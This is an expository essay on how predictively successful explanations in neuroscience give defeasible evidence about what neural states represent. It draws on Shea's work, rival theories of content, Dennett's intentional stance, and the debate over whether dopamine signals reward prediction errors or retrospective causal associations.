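# How predictively successful explanations give evidence of what internal states represent

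## What representational content is and why it is hard to assign

Psychologists and neuroscientists explain much of what animals and people do by saying that states inside them represent things, such as the place where food lies, the speed of a ball or the face of a relative. Philosophers call what a state represents its content, which can be any object, property or condition. A claim that a particular state has a particular content is a content ascription, and there is no agreed account of what makes one true. In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), the philosopher Nicholas Shea mentions several disputes that depend on what makes an ascription true, including whether infants represent what other people believe or only keep track of how they behave. The two sides can agree about everything an infant responds to and does, and still disagree about what it represents.

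### Content, vehicle and error

A car's fuel gauge is a simple example of representation. The needle's position is the vehicle, meaning the physical state that carries the content. When the needle is at the halfway mark, its content is that the tank is half full. If the tank is half full, the gauge is accurate. If the float has stuck and the tank is nearly empty, the gauge misrepresents the fuel level. The needle's position and its effect on the driver are the same in both cases, so the gauge's accuracy depends on something outside it, the amount of fuel in the tank. Yet the difference between accuracy and error explains why one driver gets home and another runs out of fuel.

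A fuel gauge has content because engineers built it to show how much fuel is left and drivers read it that way. Brain states have no such readers. If their content came from someone's interpretation, the interpreter's thoughts would also need a source of content, and the regress would never end. So at least some states must have content without an interpreter, and most theorists want to explain that content using things that don't already involve meaning, such as causes, correlations or evolutionary history.

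Place cells are a scientific example. These neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation, fire when an animal is in a certain spot. The vehicle is a pattern of firing, and the content neuroscientists ascribe to it is a location. If the pattern represents the wrong location, Shea notes, the rat will set off in the wrong direction and miss its food.

Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, deliberately produced something close to this error. They trained mice to run along a two-metre virtual track and to stop and lick for sugar water in a reward zone. Then, before the mice reached the zone, they used light to activate cells that normally fire there. On average only about 14 of the targeted cells responded, but the mice began licking where they were, short of the reward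 zone. When the researchers instead activated start-of-track cells at the same point, the mice ran past the reward zone more often than they did under reward-cell activation. Activating a larger number of neurons that were not place cells did not increase licking.

The experiment is good evidence that these cells help to drive behaviour, but weaker evidence about exactly what they represent. Reward-zone cells normally fire while a mouse is slowing down and licking, and start-zone cells fire while it is running fast, so "stop and lick" and "keep running" would fit the two results about as well as two locations do. Evidence from outside the manipulation favours locations. For instance, the recorded cells had firing fields spread along the whole track.

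Whether a state represents anything is a separate question from what it represents. Smoke "means" fire in the sense that it is a sign of fire, but it cannot be false, because if there was no fire, the smoke never meant that there was one. Many philosophers think the capacity for error distinguishes real representations from signs of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* therefore treats representational status and content as different problems. Shea prefers to answer both questions at once, because he thinks that whatever gives a state its particular content also makes it a representation.

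### Too many correlations

Correlational information is an obvious starting point for explaining content. A state R carries correlational information about a condition C when R occurring changes the probability of C, so that P(C | R) differs from P(C). For example, smoke at the windows raises the probability of a fire in the house, and certain firing in the visual cortex raises the probability that a vertical edge is in view.

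Any one state carries information of this sort about many things, which makes its content hard to assign. Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes a set of neurons in the dragonfly that fire only when a small target, one or two degrees across in the visual field, moves in a particular direction. When they fire, the dragonfly swerves to intercept the target, and it catches its prey about 95% of the time. The firing raises the probability that a mosquito is near, but also that a small black dot is moving, that something nutritious is present, and that a certain pattern of light is on the retina. Some of these candidates, such as the mosquito and the light pattern, lie at different points on the causal chain from the insect to the neuron. Others, such as being black and being nutritious, are different properties of the same insect. A theory that rules out the retinal pattern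 may therefore still not settle whether the firing represents prey or a dot.

We can't determine what an internal state represents just by picking whatever it correlates with most strongly. In an example from Shea's *Naturalising Representational Content* (2013), a state that roughly tracks predators will track a certain pattern of shadow on the retina more tightly, because the shadow is closer to the state in the causal chain and other things cast it too. A weak correlation can also be the one that matters. An animal may do well to flee at a sign that makes a predator only slightly more likely, since ignoring a real predator would kill it.

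The view that a state represents whatever it correlates with most strongly also faces what philosophers call the disjunction problem. For any conditions C and D, P(C or D | R) is at least as high as P(C | R). A shape in the sky, for example, is more likely to be an eagle or a crow than to be an eagle. On this view, a long disjunction would always do at least as well as any single condition in it. If the disjunction listed everything that ever triggered the state, the state could never be wrong. A person who mistook a fox for a dog in poor light would have correctly detected a dog-or-fox.

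The same difficulty arises in human neuroscience. Researchers ascribe the content *face* to activity in the fusiform gyrus, a strip of cortex involved in recognising faces. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (Heemskerk, 2025) points out that this activity also varies with the presence of a *face-like shape* or *two dots above a curved line*.

### Four families of theory

Informational theories start from correlation and add a condition to narrow down which correlations count. In 1981 Fred Dretske proposed that a state indicates a condition only if, given the state, the probability of the condition is 1. He later added that a state gets its content when learning recruits it to control behaviour because of what it indicates. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, argues that this approach faces a dilemma. If the correlation must be perfect during learning, content is determinate,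 but the animal cannot make mistakes while it learns, as real learners constantly do. If a looser correlation is enough, mistakes are possible, but content is indeterminate, because a state that guides a bird's pecking will correlate to some degree with houseflies, flies, prey and small dark moving specks, all of which go along with the reward.

Jerry Fodor proposed a different test for which causes determine what a state means. He argued that the "dog" state means *dog* because foxes trigger it only because dogs do, whereas dogs would trigger it even if foxes did not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* reports the standard objection, which seems fair, that it is hard to see why a brain event would depend on dogs in this asymmetric way unless it already meant *dog*.

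Teleosemantic theories, which Ruth Millikan and David Papineau launched in 1984, ground content in function. For example, the height of a mercury column depends on both temperature and air pressure, and whether the instrument is a thermometer or a pressure gauge depends on which it is meant to measure. A trait's function is usually defined as the effect for which selection favoured it, so a trait can have a function without a designer. When a honeybee returns from nectar, it dances, and other bees fly in a direction and for a distance that match the dance. On Millikan's account, the dance represents the condition that explains why such flights benefited past colonies, such as nectar 400 metres away in the direction of the sun. If the nectar has gone, the dance is false, because a thing keeps its function even when it fails to perform it.

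The standard difficulty is that selection acts on whole chains of effects. Suppose a gene in an antelope changes the shape of its haemoglobin, which raises oxygen uptake, which lets the animal climb to richer pasture and so stay healthier. Every link helped the gene spread, so an appeal to function alone does not single one out. Millikan's extra conditions exclude some candidate contents, but Artiga argues that they still leave several properties of the prey as candidates. An appeal to function may also fail to cover many of the states that interest psychologists, because those states arise through learning and natural selection never acted on them directly.

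Structural theories hold that a structural correspondence, a match between relations among internal states and relations among things in the world, fixes what the states represent. Distances between marks on a map, for example, mirror distances between towns, and many neuroscientists think the hippocampus holds a map in something like this sense. The objection is that with enough internal states and a free choice of relations, one can find some correspondence with almost anything, so structural theories need a further reason to count one match and ignore the rest.

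According to inferential-role theories, a state gets its content from its place in a network of other states. The concept *dog* is about dogs because seeing something brown and furry leads a thinker to apply the concept, and applying it leads to the thought that this thing might bite. If every such transition counts, then learning one new fact about dogs changes the content of the concept and of every concept connected to it, and no two people ever share a thought. If only some count, the theorist has to say which, and this has proved difficult, partly because psychologists have found that people seldom store concepts as definitions and rely far more on typical examples. The approach has had little success in explaining content in non-mental terms, except for logical words such as "and", where a few rules of inference plausibly give the whole meaning.

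### The frog and the limits of intuition

Philosophers had several theories of representational content and didn't agree on the right answers, so they mostly tested the theories against intuitions about cases. The best-known case is a frog that snaps at anything small, dark and moving. This gets the frog fed because most such things in its habitat are flies. Cells in its visual system fire before it snaps. Does their firing represent a fly, food, or a small dark moving thing?

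What a frog's internal state represents determines when the frog is in error. If the frog snaps at a passing pellet, its state is false if its content is *fly*, but true if its content is *small dark moving thing*. The frog's behaviour does not show which content is correct, since it snaps either way. Fodor used the case to argue that selection does not settle the content, because if flies and small dark moving things always came together, snapping at either was equally adaptive. The usual reply is that selection is causal, so hearts were selected for pumping and not for thumping, though the two always came together. This reply does not settle the frog's case, because both properties contributed causally to selection. The frog got fed by detecting small dark moving things, and detecting them was adaptive because they were food.

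Philosophers disagree about what the frog's state represents. Nicholas Agar proposed *small, dark, moving food*. Karen Neander argued that it represents only the visible features, and Papineau that states of creatures without beliefs and desires have no determinate content. Each proposal fits a particular theory, and a frog can't report what it represents. Shea describes the outcome as an impasse of "conflicting and often theory-driven intuitions".

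Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact physical copy of himself created by accident. Swampman has no history of selection, so on a teleosemantic theory his states have no content, which many people find absurd. Dretske replied by imagining a chance replica of his old Tercel. In the replica, the needle of the "gas gauge" does not move with the fuel. Nobody designed the gauge to do anything, so there is nothing it fails to do, though people are inclined to call it broken. Dretske suggested that if we should give up that intuition, perhaps we should give up the one about Swampman too. People who think Swampman would be conscious, and that things would therefore seem some way to him, have reason to resist the comparison, and intuition alone does not settle who is right.

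Intuition is a particularly poor guide to the states that neuroscientists study. Shea restricts his theory to what he calls subpersonal representations. A state is subpersonal in his sense if what fixes its content does not depend on the state being conscious, justifying beliefs for the person, serving as a reason that people give one another, or having the structure of a sentence. The processing that adjusts a walker's gait on a crowded pavement is an example. The restriction excludes conscious thoughts and ordinary beliefs and desires, which is a real drawback because they are what most people have in mind when they wonder how thoughts can be about things. However, it leaves simpler cases in which researchers can often find the vehicles and measure them.

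People have at least some authority to say what their own beliefs mean, though psychologists have found them unreliable when they explain their own behaviour. Nobody has that authority over what a frog's visual neurons represent, because no one is aware of these states from the inside. People also get no practice in everyday life at judging what such states represent, and no correction when they judge wrongly.

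Professional training may not help much in assigning content. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, asked 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers to rate six ways of describing brain activity recorded while people looked at stimuli such as faces and houses. The respondents preferred causal wording, such as saying that a brain area "responds to" a face, and were uncertain about saying that it "represents" one. The survey bears more on whether a state represents anything than on which content it has, so it counts only indirectly against expert judgement about the frog. But people who are unsure whether a state represents anything are unlikely to be reliable about what it represents.

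Intuition can rule out outlandish assignments of content. For example, a theory on which every mental state represented that today is Tuesday would give determinate contents, but everyone would be right to reject it. However, intuition does not settle whether a state represents *fly*, *food* or *small dark moving thing*, and the theories disagree about such cases.

Many philosophers now look to scientific practice to work out what states represent, a shift that Schulte (2023), in *Mental Content*, discusses as the "explanatory turn". Shea holds that a theory of content should be judged by how well it accounts for the way contents explain behaviour. Scientists already give explanations of this kind. For example, they take a pattern of firing in a rat's brain to represent a location, and use that to predict where the rat will go. If the prediction comes true, how much reason does that give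 to believe that the pattern represents that location rather than one of the many other things it correlates with?

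## How a successful explanation gives a defeasible reason to assign content

Shea thinks that a successful prediction gives some reason to believe in the contents behind it, provided that two other things are true. Researchers must have evidence about what goes on inside the animal, and their explanation must really depend on the contents it ascribes. He makes the argument in a few sentences of his 2013 paper, and it has roughly this structure:

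1. An information-processing explanation successfully predicts how a system behaves.
2. Evidence about the system's internal states supports the explanation.
3. The explanation relies on those states having particular contents.
4. So there is a defeasible reason to believe that the states are representations and have those contents.

Later evidence could show that the explanation assigns the wrong contents and still leave good reason to think that the states represent something. Shea doesn't ask philosophers to accept either claim just because scientists make it. Scientists may be wrong about which contents a system processes, or may talk about representation when their explanation would work just as well without it.

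The second premise needs care, because researchers often describe internal evidence in words that already assume representation. Taylor and Williamson (2022), in *Evidence and Cognition*, discuss a brain-imaging study by Chen and colleagues, who recorded people's brain activity while they watched a film and then described it aloud. The activity patterns during recall were specific to individual events in the story and similar across people. Chen's team concluded that people's brains share a spatial organisation for memory representations.

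Taylor and Williamson show that theorists could disagree about what the evidence for this conclusion was. Some would say it was the activity patterns alone. Others would include the claim that memory representations exist, because without it the patterns are just activity. If the evidence includes that claim, using the study to argue that the patterns represent something would be circular. Shea's second premise therefore has to rest on facts that a sceptic about representation could accept, such as when a neuron fires, what its firing correlates with, and what changes when someone silences it.

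### From behaviour to content in four steps

Shea recommends a four-step procedure for checking whether an explanation relies on content. The first step is to identify something about how the system behaves in relation to its environment. The second is to find an explanation of this behaviour that ascribes contents. The third is to work out how the explanation succeeds, and the fourth is to ask what kind of property content would have to be for the explanation to succeed in that way.

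Shea's paper uses research on how people learn from reward as its example, but Shea's 2018 book has a simpler one. Trainers reward a monkey for choosing whichever of two buckets holds more objects, and the monkey usually gets the bucket with more objects, however they are arranged. The proposed explanation for this success is that activity in one group of neurons in the parietal cortex represents how many objects are in one bucket, activity in another group represents how many are in the other, and the monkey reaches for the bucket whose neurons are more active.

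This explanation works because activity in each group of neurons rises with the number of objects in its bucket, and the difference in activity controls the monkey's reach. It also accounts for errors, since the monkey may choose the emptier bucket if one group is too active for the number of objects in its bucket. For the explanation to work this way, content can't be a property of the neurons alone. Their firing rates explain why the monkey's arm moves left, but explaining why the monkey so often ends up with the fuller bucket requires saying how those rates relate to the buckets.

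The third step can fail. Shea leaves open that there may be no good account of why an explanation succeeds, or that the account may not involve content. In either case, the prediction doesn't support the ascription of content.

Behaviour shows which outputs go with which inputs, but many internal processes could produce the same pattern. Three people might all give 322 as the product of 23 and 14 but reach it differently. One multiplies in columns, working out 92 and 230 and adding them. Another adds up twenty-three 14s, going through 14, 28, 42 and so on without ever reaching 92. The third has memorised the answer. Shea calls the series of steps a system goes through its algorithm, and he holds that there is a fact about which algorithm a given system uses. Researchers can look for it directly, by recording or altering the system's internal states, or indirectly, by studying the system's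 mistakes and what interferes with its performance.

Even complete knowledge of a device's internal steps can leave open what it represents. Shea imagines a device that takes in two groups of shapes on a screen. It cuts each shape in the first group into as many pieces as there are shapes in the second, and each shape in the second group into as many pieces as there are shapes in the first. It then joins the pieces in pairs, one from each group. Suppose the first group has three shapes with a total area of 12 square centimetres, and the second has two shapes with a total area of 8. Each group is cut into six pieces, and the device produces six shapes with a total area of 20. It could be multiplying three by two or adding 12 and 8.

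According to Shea, what the device computes depends on what it is for. It adds areas if a printer uses it to work out how much ink two patterns will need, and it multiplies numbers if a teacher uses it to show children how to multiply. The internal workings are identical in both cases, but even the vehicles differ, because the boundaries between shapes matter for multiplication and not for addition.

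For a monkey's brain, what the monkey has learned to do or what its ancestors evolved to do takes the place of the printer or the teacher. This is why Shea first asks about behaviour in relation to the environment. A record of the monkey's arm movements that left out the buckets would give no reason to prefer one content over another.

### What could defeat the reason

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* defines a defeasible argument as one that is rationally compelling but not deductively valid. Its premises support the conclusion, but further information can remove that support. In his own *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock distinguishes two ways this can happen. One is through a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to think the conclusion is false. For example, someone who has seen many swans, all of them white, has a reason to believe that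 all swans are white, and a black swan is a rebutting defeater for that conclusion.

An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the original reason supports its conclusion. Suppose Herbert, an ornithologist, says that some swans are not white, and a reliable friend then says that Herbert is incompetent. Herbert's word is no longer a good reason to believe that some swans are not white, though he may still be right. Scott Sturgeon has argued that an undercutting defeater works only in combination with a further belief about what the original belief is based on. Casullo (2018) denies this in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*. The dispute makes little difference to content ascriptions, because scientists normally publish what their ascriptions are based on.

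Evidence that a state represents something other than what researchers thought is a rebutting defeater. Suppose that in all the monkey's trials, the bucket with more objects also had the larger total surface area. The researchers then offer the monkey a choice between a few large objects and many small ones. If the neurons' activity and the monkey's choices follow surface area, this is reason to believe that the neurons represent area instead of number, but not reason to doubt that they represent something.

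Before anyone ran those extra trials, the two hypotheses would have predicted the monkey's behaviour equally well. Bayes' rule shows why this matters. If E is the evidence, then

P(number | E) / P(area | E) = [P(E | number) / P(E | area)] × [P(number) / P(area)].

When both hypotheses make E equally likely, P(E | number) / P(E | area) equals 1, so the evidence doesn't change the odds between them. More successful predictions of the same kind wouldn't either. Pollock calls a similar situation collective defeat. If Jones says that it is raining and Smith, who is just as reliable, says that it isn't, a person in a windowless room should believe neither. Similarly, an equally good rival explanation cancels the reason to believe that the monkey's neurons represent number. But both explanations imply that the neurons carry some quantity which the monkey compares across the buckets, and the successful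 predictions still support that.

Researchers may also find that the system doesn't use the state at all, which undercuts the ascription without favouring any other content. Shea gives an example from the lateral intraparietal area, a part of the parietal cortex. Neuroscientists widely assumed that a signal there was important, but when Katz and colleagues silenced it with a drug, the animals' behaviour did not change. The signal's known correlations still held, but they were no longer good evidence that it helped to produce the behaviour. This defeater can itself be defeated, since other areas may have made up for the loss.

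Sometimes a content fits the causal facts but adds nothing to the explanation. Shea uses William Ramsey's example of a rifle. Pulling the trigger drives the firing pin forward, which ignites the charge and fires the bullet. One could say that the pin's movement represents that someone has pulled the trigger and instructs the cartridge to fire. This predicts the rifle's behaviour perfectly, and anyone can take the rifle apart to check the mechanism. But the talk of representation only renames steps that the mechanical description already covers.

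Leaving content out of the explanation does lose something in the monkey's case. A bucket of five objects can send many different patterns of light to the monkey's eyes, and the monkey can pick it up with many different movements. These episodes share the number of objects and the bucket the monkey ends up with. A description that went step by step from light to nerve impulses to muscles would treat each episode as different. Shea calls this "bridging", and it is his main reason for thinking that content can add to an explanation. Others are less convinced, including Frances Egan, who regards such contents as a gloss that is useful to the theorist.

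Strictly speaking, the rifle example shows how the third premise can be false, whereas Pollock's defeaters don't challenge an argument's premises. This distinction matters less in practice, where researchers often judge that an explanation relies on content simply because it is phrased in terms of representation. That reason is weak, and a closer look at the explanation can easily undercut it.

### Prediction without internal vehicles

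Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, comes close to saying that successful prediction is enough to assign content, without any evidence from inside the system. In his strategy, the intentional stance, one treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. In his example, someone overhears Mrs Gardner on the telephone as she learns that the caller will be home within the hour with the boss, and asks the caller to bring a bottle of wine. The listener can predict that a car will soon pull up with two people and a bottle in it. A Martian who knew only physics could make the same prediction, but would have to calculate a vast number of physical interactions, including those that slow the car at a junction to avoid a collision. For Dennett, having beliefs consists in being a system whose behaviour this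 strategy predicts reliably and in detail.

A correct prediction doesn't support assigning a belief if we could have made the same prediction without it. One could predict that a lectern will stay where it is because it believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. This prediction comes true, but everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put, so assigning the belief adds no predictive power. Dennett also insists that whether the strategy succeeds is an objective matter, and that people's behaviour contains real patterns which the Martian would miss.

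Dennett and Shea differ over the role of a system's internal workings in deciding what it represents. The intentional stance is neutral about how a system works, and on Dennett's view two interpretations of a person could be about equally good, with nothing further to make one of them correct. On Shea's view, the internal steps can sometimes decide between such interpretations, just as they could show whether a person had multiplied in columns or by repeated addition. Their disagreement is limited, though. Dennett was writing about the beliefs of whole people and animals, while Shea's theory covers subpersonal states. Dennett also argues that only a system with a complicated interior could behave flexibly enough to have rich beliefs. Shea accepts that the intentional stance may be the whole truth about systems whose workings do not divide into separate vehicles.

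Shea argues that real vehicles allow predictions that successful interpretation alone does not, including predictions about how errors spread. Suppose a system detects the colour and motion of small patches in a scene, then combines them to work out how whole surfaces are moving. If it gets a patch's colour wrong, it is likely to get a surface's motion wrong too. If an error arises only at the later stage, its representations of the patches should still be correct. Shea limits this prediction to systems that process information in one direction, and brains have many backward connections, so it will often hold only approximately.

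Another prediction is that representations come and go one at a time. A rat exploring a new place learns its locations gradually, which Shea explains by saying that it gains new vehicles while keeping the old ones. He argues that if contents only summarised the rat's behaviour, it would be unclear why they should change bit by bit. This argument seems insufficient against Dennett, whose rule for ascribing beliefs is to credit a system with the relevant truths that its experience has made available. He too would expect a rat that has just seen a new corner to gain a belief about that corner and keep its other beliefs.

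Damage is a better test. Dennett says that malfunctions can leave a system in a state that can't be described from the intentional stance, whereas someone who believes in separate vehicles can predict that destroying one will remove one capacity and spare the rest. But this prediction depends on how the system stores information. If the same connections store many items, damaging them could blur all the items slightly without erasing any.

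These predictions are better evidence that there are separate vehicles than of what the vehicles represent. Artificially raising the activity of the neurons for one bucket should make the monkey choose that bucket too often, whether the neurons represent the number of objects or their total surface area.

### False theories that predicted well

Shea's argument infers from an explanation's success that part of it is true, and the history of science gives some reason to distrust that inference. Larry Laudan attacked it in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), arguing against scientific realists, who take the success of our best theories as a sign that they are at least roughly true. His list of theories that succeeded for a time but were false, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, includes the theory that heat is a fluid called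 caloric and the theory that light travels through an invisible medium called the ether. Laudan suggested that for every successful theory whose central terms refer to real things, one could find half a dozen successful theories whose central terms do not.

The ratio of six to one is hard to take seriously, since there is no agreed way to count theories or decide how much success qualifies. Some of Laudan's examples, such as the theory that illness comes from an imbalance of bodily fluids, also had far weaker evidence than current science has. But later lists by Timothy Lyons and Peter Vickers contain more impressive cases. For instance, Niels Bohr's model of the atom, which physicists have since abandoned, correctly predicted the spectral lines of ionised helium. A few cases like this are enough to show that a theory can correctly predict striking results while being wrong about what causes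 them.

Realists usually reply that success supports only those parts of a theory that helped to produce it. In the nineteenth century, Augustin-Jean Fresnel worked out equations for how much light reflects where two materials meet, and he thought of light as a vibration in the ether. James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism kept the equations, though physicists came to interpret them in terms of electromagnetic fields. On this view, Fresnel's successful predictions were evidence for the equations but not for the ether, which did not help to produce them. Kyle Stanford objects that realists use hindsight. They find the parts of an old theory that survive today and assume that those parts are true and also produced its success, so it is no surprise that the parts they call true are the parts they credit with the success. Stathis Psillos answers that historians can work out which parts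 of a theory produced its predictions without asking which parts survived.

The realist reply suits Shea's argument well, because his third premise already limits the support to contents that the explanation relies on. Stanford's objection also has less force here than in the history of physics, because neuroscientists can silence or alter a state now and see whether the behaviour changes as the explanation predicts, rather than waiting a century to see which parts of the explanation survive.

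But such experiments test whether a state contributes to behavior, and they often leave open which description of its content is right. Fresnel's equations correctly described how light reflects, even though he was wrong about what was vibrating. Similarly, an account on which the monkey compares two quantities could still be correct if the quantities turned out not to be numbers of objects. The monkey's successful choices are therefore stronger evidence that it compares quantities than that its neurons represent number. To support the claim about number, researchers need predictions that would fail if the neurons represented something else.

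## Evidence from internal states: the case of reward learning

The main example in Shea's 2013 paper is how people learn from reward. Someone repeatedly makes quick choices between options that give a reward only some of the time, and gradually comes to favour the ones that do so more often. The leading explanation is that the brain keeps an estimate of how much reward to expect, and corrects it when the reward is larger or smaller. Other explanations can predict the same choices, so researchers needed evidence from inside the brain to decide between them.

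### Learning from errors

The explanation relies on an algorithm called temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto brought into psychology and biology in the early 1980s. At each step, the learner computes

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Here s is the situation the learner was just in, s′ is the one it has moved into, and r is the reward it has just received. V(s), the value of s, is the learner's estimate of all the reward still to come from s. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. δ is the reward prediction error, which is positive when things turn out better than the learner expected and negative when worse. The learner then corrects its estimate by adding αδ to V(s), where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1.

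Suppose that a light comes on without warning in each trial. A drop of juice worth 1 follows a second later in the first three trials, but not in the fourth. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 1. Every value starts at 0, and for simplicity, the value of waiting for the light stays at 0. When the light comes on, no juice has arrived yet, so the error is V(light). When the juice is due, no further reward is expected, so the error is r − V(light).

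| Trial | Juice | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due | V(light) after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | +0.75 | +0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0 | +0.875 | −0.875 | 0.4375 |
| 5 | 1 | +0.4375 | +0.5625 | 0.71875 |

Over the first three trials, the error shrinks at the juice and grows at the light. On the fourth, it is strongly negative when the juice should have come.

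### Why choices do not reveal the error

A learner could arrive at the same values without computing an error. After each trial, the value becomes V + α(r − V), which equals (1 − α)V + αr. With α at 0.5, the learner could add half the old value to half the new reward without calculating the difference between them.

It could also do without a running estimate. Applying the same formula to earlier and earlier trials gives

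V = αr₁ + α(1 − α)r₂ + α(1 − α)²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the latest reward, r₂ is the one before it, and so on. This is a weighted average of remembered rewards in which recent ones count most. For the five trials in the table, it comes to 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.125 × 1 + 0.0625 × 1 + 0.03125 × 1 = 0.71875, the same value as before.

If these learners all use their values in the same way to choose, they will make the same choices and mistakes. But only the first contains a state that equals −0.875 when the juice fails to arrive. A difference like this can show up in neural data, which Shea says have been important in deciding between theories of reward learning.

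### What dopamine neurons do

The best-known neural data come from monkeys. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) described recordings from single neurons in the midbrain that release dopamine, a chemical that affects learning and movement. In one task, a monkey got a drop of juice for touching a lever when a small light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing fell below its normal rate at the moment the juice would have come.

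These results match the table closely. The drop in firing is especially informative because it came more than a second after the light, with no other stimulus in between. Something in the monkey's brain must have kept track of when the juice was due. Later experiments by Schultz's laboratory supported this. When the juice came half a second early or late, the neurons again fired in response to it, but their firing dropped at the usual time only when the juice was late.

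The recordings show only when neurons fired and when juice arrived, and Schultz and colleagues acknowledge that saying the neurons encode expectations is already an interpretation. But the recordings do rule out some simple accounts of what the firing represents. If it represented that a reward had arrived, the neurons should have kept responding to juice after the monkeys were trained, but they did not.

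The burst at the light is harder to interpret. The error at that moment equals the value of the light, so the burst could represent the prediction itself. Maes and colleagues tested this in rats in 2020, using an effect called blocking. A rat that has learned that a light predicts food will learn little about a sound that later accompanies the light, because the light already predicts the food. The researchers briefly suppressed dopamine neurons at the start of the familiar cue. If the burst had carried the prediction, the food should have become surprising again and the rats should have learned about the new cue, but they still didn't. The same suppression did stop rats from learning about a cue that led to the familiar one, as it should if the burst is an error that drives learning.

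Sutton and Barto had not designed their algorithm to fit dopamine neurons, which makes the match more impressive. But the match was not predicted in advance. According to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, the 1997 proposal built on more than a decade of recordings. The model did make new predictions. For example, if a monkey learns that one light leads to a second light and then to juice, leaving out the second light should make the neurons' firing dip at the time that light was due.

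### Looking for the error in people

Researchers can rarely record from single neurons in people, so they usually look for the error with functional MRI, which detects changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. In the method called model-based imaging, they begin by fitting a learning model to a person's choices. If the person chooses between A and B, the model might give the probability of choosing A as

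P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V(A) − V(B)))),

where β sets how closely choices follow values. The researchers find the α and β that make the person's actual choices most probable. They then run the model through the choices the person made and the rewards that followed, which gives a value and an error for every trial. After allowing for the delay in the blood response, they search for places where the signal rises and falls from trial to trial with one of these quantities.

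Using this method, *Is Avoiding an Aversive Outcome Rewarding?* found a signal matching the error in the ventral striatum, a deep brain region that many dopamine neurons project to. *Individuals with problem gambling and obsessive-compulsive disorder learn through distinct reinforcement mechanisms* found the same signal in healthy volunteers when they learned the outcome of a choice, and found that activity in the medial prefrontal cortex matched the value of the chosen option while they were deciding. The model requires both quantities, at different times, so finding both is better evidence than finding either alone.

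An important weakness of the method is that the error depends partly on the reward itself. In the five trials above, the amount of juice has a correlation of 0.92 with the error at the time the juice was due. A brain area that responded only to reward would therefore look much like one that computed an error. A stricter test is to check whether the same reward produces a lower signal when the person expected more. Even if an area passes this test, the brain may not use the error signal it carries.

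### A representation of an expectation

If the dopamine signal is an error signal, we can still ask exactly what it represents. In *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), Shea argues that it represents something about the content of another representation. The brain has a state that represents how much reward an action will bring on average. The dopamine signal represents that this amount differs from the reward just received, and by how much. Its content also includes an instruction to raise or lower the expectation in proportion.

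On Shea's definition, the signal must be about the content of another representation, not just about the representation itself. A mechanic's note that a fuel gauge reads a quarter of a tank too low is about the content of a representation, whereas a note that the gauge's needle is bent is about the representation but not its content. Shea thinks the dopamine signal is like the first note. Philosophers often associate representing other representations with sophisticated abilities, such as thinking about other people's beliefs, so it is surprising to find it in a fairly simple learning system.

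A simpler proposal is that the signal represents that there is more or less reward than usual. This differs from Shea's proposal when the expectation is wrong. On the second trial in the table, the juice is worth 1, as it was on the first, but the learner expects only 0.5, so the error is +0.5. There is no more juice than usual, so the simpler content would be false. Yet the signal has done what learning requires by raising an expectation that was too low. Shea's content is true here and explains why the correction helps. This is a good reason to prefer it, provided that the brain does compare rewards with an expectation.

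*Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* considers an account like Shea's for the error signals in predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input. The paper notes that scientists have found the signals Shea discusses, whereas the error signals in predictive processing are hypothetical. An argument from internal evidence can't support claims about what these hypothetical signals represent until someone finds them.

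### A rival that works backwards

Shea wrote in 2014 that the error account of dopamine was "as strong a scientific consensus as a philosopher could possibly hope for". Eight years later, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, argued that it was wrong. They proposed that animals learn by looking back from a reward to what came before it. If a cue came before rewards more often than chance would explain, the animal treats it as a likely cause. It can then use Bayes' rule to turn this into a prediction:

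P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) / P(cue).

On this account, dopamine signals that an event's causes are worth learning about. The causes of juice are worth learning about from the start, and those of a light become so when the animal learns that the light leads to juice. The signal would then be about an event in the world, and Shea would be wrong that it is about the content of an expectation.

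Jeong and colleagues showed in simulations that their account reproduces many of the results that had supported the error account, including blocking and the effects of larger or more likely rewards. It can also accommodate what Maes and colleagues found, because a dopamine response to a cue would lead the animal to learn what causes that cue. Jeong and colleagues then measured dopamine release in part of the ventral striatum of mice, in eleven tests where the two accounts led to different predictions.

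In one test, mice that had never tasted sugar water in the laboratory received drops of it at random moments, on average 12 seconds apart. If dopamine signals a prediction error, the dopamine response should start high and fall slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. If the retrospective account is right, the response should grow, because it depends on comparing the recent rate of rewards with a baseline rate, and both start close to zero. The response grew in every mouse. The mice licked up the sugar eagerly from the first drop, so they did not need time to learn that it was good.

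In another test, mice learned to expect sugar 3 seconds after a tone. The researchers then permanently delayed the sugar to 9 seconds. The error account predicts a dip in dopamine at 3 seconds, when the sugar fails to arrive, but there was none. The method could detect such dips, since one appeared when the researchers left out the sugar altogether.

The team also trained mice on a sequence of two cues followed by sugar, while suppressing their dopamine neurons from the second cue until the sugar arrived. In simulations of the error account, this suppression resulted in no learning, but every mouse learned.

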